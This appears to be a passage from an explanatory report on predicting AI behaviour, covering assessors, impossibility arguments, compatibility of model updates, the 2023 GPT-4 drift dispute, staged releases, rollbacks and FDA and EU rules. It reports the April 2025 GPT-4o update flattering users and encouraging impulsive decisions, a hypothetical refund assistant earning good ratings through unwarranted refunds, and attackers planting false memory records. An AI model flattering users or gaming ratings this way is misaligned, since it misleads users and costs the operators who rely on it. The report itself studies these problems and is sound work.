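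*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contrasts assessors with models that compare a task's demands with a system's abilities. For example, one might rate how much arithmetic and knowledge of the shop's rules a message requires, and rate the assistant on the same scales. If the assistant usually fails above a certain level of arithmetic, the operator can see why a new message is risky, whereas an assessor may give only a probability. Item response theory, an older statistical method for such ratings, estimates a question's difficulty from the answers that other systems or people gave to it. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), this method can therefore predict results only on questions that systems have already attempted.

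Assessors have the same weakness as clean tests, because the tasks they are trained on have to resemble the new ones. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) cites a study in which language models predicted results across several tasks but did not generalise well to unfamiliar ones. *PredictaBoard* (2025) therefore tests assessors on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task. It scores language models and assessors in pairs, because a slightly less accurate model may be more useful if an assessor can predict its failures.

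Rare failures are also hard for an assessor to learn to predict. If 1 message in 200 leads to a wrong refund, 10,000 labelled messages contain only about 50 examples. The assistant's randomness further limits how accurately an assessor can predict its behaviour, just as it limits a human guesser.

### Arguments that prediction is impossible

Some writers argue that no amount of testing could make an AI system predictable. One argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation about properties of what programs do, such as whether they ever issue a refund. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can give the right answer for every program.

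No program can always tell whether another program will issue a refund. Any program M can be turned into a new one that first runs M and then issues a refund. The new program issues a refund only if M finishes. A checker that could always predict the refund could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all possible programs. The refund assistant is one program with limits on the length of its messages and replies, so it always finishes. The operator can run it to find out what it does with a given message, state and random draw. But she can test only a sample of messages, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of 100 tokens. She can also make some properties easy to prove. For example, if a short payment program blocks any refund above £50,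 its developer can prove that no larger refund will go through, whatever the assistant requests.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives the proof. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any human.

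The proof shows less than it seems to. Someone can predict many of a system's decisions, such as looking up an order before refunding it, without being able to predict all of them. A person with a copy of the system and its exact inputs can also run the copy first and see what it does, just as a weak chess player with a copy of Deep Blue can name its next move. That person has a forecast even if it came from the copy. *On Controllability of AI* also accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, but expects it to work less well for very capable systems in new situations.

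The argument is still a good reason to doubt any list of the ways a capable system might pursue a goal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a long-running model, staff saw failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed, and the company paused access.

Yudkowsky's chess example, which he and Bostrom used in their discussion of Deep Blue, suggests that an observer may be able to predict the result of a game without predicting the moves. Using chess ratings, an observer can forecast that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score about 91 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, without knowing how either will play. The forecast relies on past games against similar opponents, so it too assumes that the future will resemble the tests.

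Chess also has fixed rules and a known definition of winning, whereas the refund assistant's operator may not know what its training rewarded. If it rewarded satisfied customers, she can reasonably forecast high ratings, and may well be right. But she could wrongly assume that the assistant will earn all of those ratings with helpful answers, when it will earn some by refunding customers who only asked a question.

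## Keeping expectations right when the system changes

The operator of the refund assistant has spent months learning which messages it gets wrong, and she handles those herself. Then the vendor installs a new model that makes fewer mistakes overall, but makes some of them on messages she has learned to trust it with. She can no longer predict its mistakes as well, so the shop may lose money even though the assistant is more accurate.

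### The compatibility score

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this effect with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that stay correct after an update:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80 to 85 in 100 cases:

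| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.90. The new version makes 15 errors instead of 20, but 8 of them are on messages the old version got right, so an operator who knew all 20 old failures would not expect them. Suppose, as before, that a right decision saves the shop £2 and a wrong one costs it £40. The shop earned £160 from the 80 messages she gave the old version. If she keeps giving the new version the same 80, the shop loses 8 × £40 − 72 × £2 = £176. Once she has learned the new pattern of errors, the shop can earn £170 from the 85 messages the new version gets right. The improvement is then worth £10 per 100 messages, but the shop loses money while she adjusts.

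A score of 0.90 is also less impressive than it looks, because a new version whose errors were unrelated to the old one's would still get right about 85 per cent of the cases the old one got right.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with a game in which players judged whether objects were defective. A player could accept an AI's recommendation, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer herself for nothing. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as all blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85 per cent. Players did better when the remaining errors were part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares, but when the update introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than players whose AI had never changed. Real systems rarely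 fail in such simple patterns, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

Ordinary retraining doesn't preserve compatibility by itself. The same researchers trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version ranked patients better, but it was wrong on 60 per cent of the cases the first version had got right.

### Training for compatibility

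A developer can train the new version to avoid new errors by adding a penalty to the usual training loss L:

L꜀ = L + λD

Here D is the same loss, counted only on examples that the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 1, a mistake on one of these examples counts double. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, a small penalty improved compatibility while reducing accuracy only slightly, but requiring nearly full compatibility reduced accuracy noticeably. Training the new version to imitate the old one's predictions worked less well, because the old version was less accurate and the new one copied its errors too.

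Language model researchers usually report the negative flip rate, the share of cases that go from right to wrong after an update. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) reduced these flips with an adapter, a small set of added weights. They trained it to match the old model's probabilities wherever it would otherwise choose a wrong token, and the new model's probabilities elsewhere. For an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter reduced flips on a test of everyday language understanding from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent of questions. But when the old model solved only 3 per cent of a set of maths problems, the method lowered the new model's score by 3 points.

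A more recent result comes from phones. A phone can adapt a language model to its owner with a personal adapter, which stops working when the manufacturer replaces the model underneath. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, have the old personal model label the owner's stored inputs and then train a new adapter to reproduce its probabilities. They compared this with retraining on the owner's original choices, for 19 people's film tags:

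| Upgrade | Accuracy, old model as teacher | Accuracy, retraining | Old successes lost, old model as teacher | Old successes lost, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 56.2% | 56.7% | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 59.5% | 61.2% | 15% | 15% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 56.7% | 57.2% | 13% | 17% |

In two of the three upgrades, people kept clearly more of the answers they were used to, but accuracy fell by half a point. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the noise, since two identical retraining runs for the same person differed by 2 to 3 points on average. People also kept more of the old mistakes, because the new adapter learns those from its teacher too. For the middle upgrade, the transfer took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20 per cent of the battery.

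An operator who can't retrain anything could instead keep both versions and send risky requests to the old one, but would need to know which requests are risky. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares warning signs across five updates of small open models. Low confidence from the new model was the best sign for multiple-choice questions, while a shift in probabilities between the two models helped more often with code and hard mathematics. Sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model fixed some regressions but lost some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three cases discussed showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

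### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

Customers of a hosted model often can't tell whether or how it has changed. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The first release of the paper reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and that the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

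The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that these tests did not distinguish changed behaviour from lost ability. The first test used only prime numbers, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100 per cent and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, although neither can recognise a prime. The programs failed largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran those marks as part of the code.

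Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers and still found a fall from 84 to 51 per cent. They attributed it partly to the June version's failure to reason step by step when asked, and concluded that GPT-4 had come to follow fewer of its users' instructions overall. This is again a change in behaviour, so the objection is sound as far as ability goes. But a programmer whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would still have found that it stopped working in June, even if GPT-4 could program as well as ever.

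The dispute also shows why a tester needs to know how much an unchanged model varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that the 2023 study found the same version gave inconsistent answers in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases. This variation alone could account for a difference of a few points between versions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

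OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released the update.

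The trial with users was a poor test for sycophancy in particular, because people often approve of flattery. The training had a similar weakness because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also tested the update's other changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that together they caused the problem.

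OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even if the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try new versions early, give more weight to experts' impressions, and announce even subtle updates. The company's published specification already discouraged sycophancy, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section on the subject. The model did the opposite of what a reader of that document would have predicted, because no release test enforced that part of it.

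### Change without a release

An assistant can also change without a new release. If it has a lasting memory, every conversation may affect the next. Ding and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong. A summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. An agent may store a procedure that worked once and repeat it where it no longer fits. An attacker can plant a false record in one conversation that affects another much later. In each case the operator sees new behaviour even though the model's version number hasn't changed.

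Learning from feedback can change a system gradually. Suppose the refund assistant learns from customers' ratings, and customers rate refunds highly. Each week's training raises the share of messages that end in a refund by a tenth, starting from 5 per cent. After eight weeks the share has more than doubled to 10.7 per cent, but it has never risen by more than one percentage point in a week. An operator who compares each week with the one before may dismiss every change as noise, so she should compare each week with a fixed starting point.

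There is some evidence that behaviour drifts during ordinary use. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses four weeks of repeated conversations with GPT-4.1 and finds that it asked distressed users steadily fewer follow-up questions. When the distress was internal, it also set boundaries or referred people elsewhere more often. The decline in questions remained when the researchers held constant how often users were distressed. But the study covers only one model, and it's unclear from the trend alone whether the cause was memory, the growing history between user and chatbot, or a change to the model.

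Models that update their own weights in use are mostly still experimental. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers taught a model twenty facts one at a time. After the twentieth, it correctly answered only 13 to 31 per cent of new questions about the first nineteen, depending on which of three methods was used to train it to reproduce a teacher's answers. It scored higher when trained on varied examples of each fact. If the refund assistant learned facts one at a time like this, it might apply a new returns rule correctly on Monday but get it wrong by Friday, after learning several other things.

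*In-Cell Learning* (2026), whose models also learn in sequence, reports a smaller loss. Turning the result of that learning into a new major version lowered average accuracy by about 0.8 points. The drop was about the same whether the new version changed 1 or 35 per cent of the stored values. An earlier draft, based on a single such event, reported no measurable drop.

These experiments measure accuracy on test questions, so they reveal little about how well a user could anticipate the changes. Much of the other research induces drift on purpose, for instance by training models on bad advice. There are few public measurements of assistants that learn from their users over months, so operators of such systems should collect their own.

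### Testing an update before customers meet it

An operator who rents a model should first pin the version by requesting a dated version instead of a general name that the vendor can point to a newer model. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through a general name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Pinning only postpones such changes, since vendors eventually retire old versions. It also doesn't stop changes in the assistant's memory or in the server's arithmetic.

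Next, she needs a fixed set of past messages with the right decision for each. It should include messages that the old version handles well, because the new version may get those wrong. She also needs to run each message more than once. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two models 2,000 questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 to 3.1, average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Most questions showed no reliable change, many of them because they were too easy or too hard to reveal one. Among the questions that were neither, 34 per cent improved and 28 per cent got worse. A comparison based on one answer per question missed 42 per cent of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the unchanged questions.

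The tests should also use the settings that customers will get. In an experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument*, a reasoning model trained on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful still answered as well as one trained only on correct advice. When the researcher switched off its reasoning, the harmful training affected its answers, and a larger share of harmful advice produced a larger shift. An operator who tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money may get behaviour that she never tested.

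She can then run the old and new versions side by side on current messages. Customers receive only the old version's decisions, and the new one works with a test copy of the payment system. Like the simulations built from past conversations, this comparison shows how the new version handles realistic messages, but not how customers would respond to it. She can count the decisions that differ without anyone having to label the right answers.

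An update is meant to change some decisions, so the operator has to decide in advance where she will accept changes. Usama and Qadir (2026) turn this into a test in *Where Did the Update Go?*. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of input the update should affect and publishes a hash of the declaration so that nobody can change it afterwards. A changed decision on any other kind of input counts as leakage.

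The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical questions and specified that only medical answers should change. The update changed 22.1 per cent of the medical answers in their test, but also 9.9 per cent of answers on other subjects, such as law. This leakage was large compared with the 0.7 per cent of answers that changed when the researchers ran the unchanged model in different batches. Accuracy outside medicine rose slightly, so an average score would have hidden the leakage.

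Another update was supposed to make the model classify science and technology news as business, but it changed 21.8 per cent of decisions outside news. Business was always option C in the training questions, so the model had partly learned to prefer the letter C. Shuffling the options reduced the share of changed decisions outside news to 7.9 per cent.

For updates of this kind, Usama and Qadir reduced leakage three- to sevenfold by also training the new model to match the old model's answers on unlabelled questions in the same format. With this added training, updates met a limit of 5 per cent after a few hundred to a few thousand test messages. The training kept large intended changes, but one of two models lost part of a small medical improvement.

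The operator should also fix the limit before she looks at the results. Suppose she will accept a leakage of 2 per cent. By the rule of three, about 150 messages without a change would be enough if she checked once, at the end. If she keeps checking and stops as soon as the results meet the limit, each check gives her another chance to pass an update by luck. In simulations with a check after every five messages, a test meant to wrongly pass 5 per cent of updates with leakage at the limit passed 33 per cent. A test designed for continuous checking needs 172 messages without a change if she chose the limit beforehand, and 451 if she didn't.

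Small changes accumulate. Four updates that each change 5 per cent of decisions outside the areas they were declared to affect can together change up to 20 per cent. A manager should therefore compare each new version with the one her staff originally learned, as well as with the previous one.

### Releasing it in stages

If the new version passes, the operator can give it a small share of real messages and increase the share gradually. This limits the damage from a fault, but a rare fault may take a long time to show up. For example, if the rate of wrong refunds has doubled from 0.5 to 1 per cent, she needs about 3,300 messages on the new version, and nine times as many on the old one, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A shop that gets 1,000 messages a day and sends a tenth of them to the new version would wait 33 days. She can shorten the wait by testing the new version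 on past messages that nearly led to wrong refunds.

Before the first stage, she should write down what would make her stop, such as a certain number of wrong refunds or complaints, and who has the authority to stop. The GPT-4o case suggests that the list should include serious doubts from people who have used the new version, even if every figure looks good. Staff also need to know which kinds of message the update affects so they can check those more carefully for a while.

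### What a rollback cannot restore

To roll back an update, operators have to restore the old prompts, settings and tool definitions as well as the old model, and they should practise this before they need it.

An operator who restores an earlier version of a faulty assistant also has to decide what to do with its saved notes. If she keeps the current notes, the restored model will read whatever the faulty version wrote. If she restores the old notes too, the assistant will forget genuine orders and promises made since the snapshot. She could remove only the faulty version's notes if each note records which version wrote it.

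As with any restore, returning to the old version does not undo refunds or e-mails already sent, and customers may have acted on the faulty version's advice. Ratings collected while the faulty version was running stay in the feedback log and can influence the next round of training unless someone excludes them. People's expectations don't automatically return to what they were either. Staff who had begun to adapt to the new version have to adapt again, and some may keep checking messages that the old version always handled well.

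### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators used to approve a product in one fixed form, which suits a system that keeps changing badly. In December 2022, the US Congress allowed makers of medical devices to have future changes approved in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

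- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with the data and the performance they must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans could, for example, plan to retrain it for new types of scanner and state the accuracy it must reach on each. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The plan can cover changes that the software makes automatically, but it can't give the device a new purpose. The FDA's guidance on these plans isn't binding, although the law behind it is.

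The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning in use, changes don't count as substantial when the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under Article 15(4), developers must eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. Both provisions will take effect on the same postponed dates as the logging duties.

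Usama and Qadir point out that the American and European rules both presuppose evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the maker said it would. They know of no earlier method that provides this evidence for language models. Their test works for systems that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as a list of diagnoses. It doesn't yet work for open-ended conversation. There, running the unchanged model in different batches altered the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of replies, and none of their updates passed the test.
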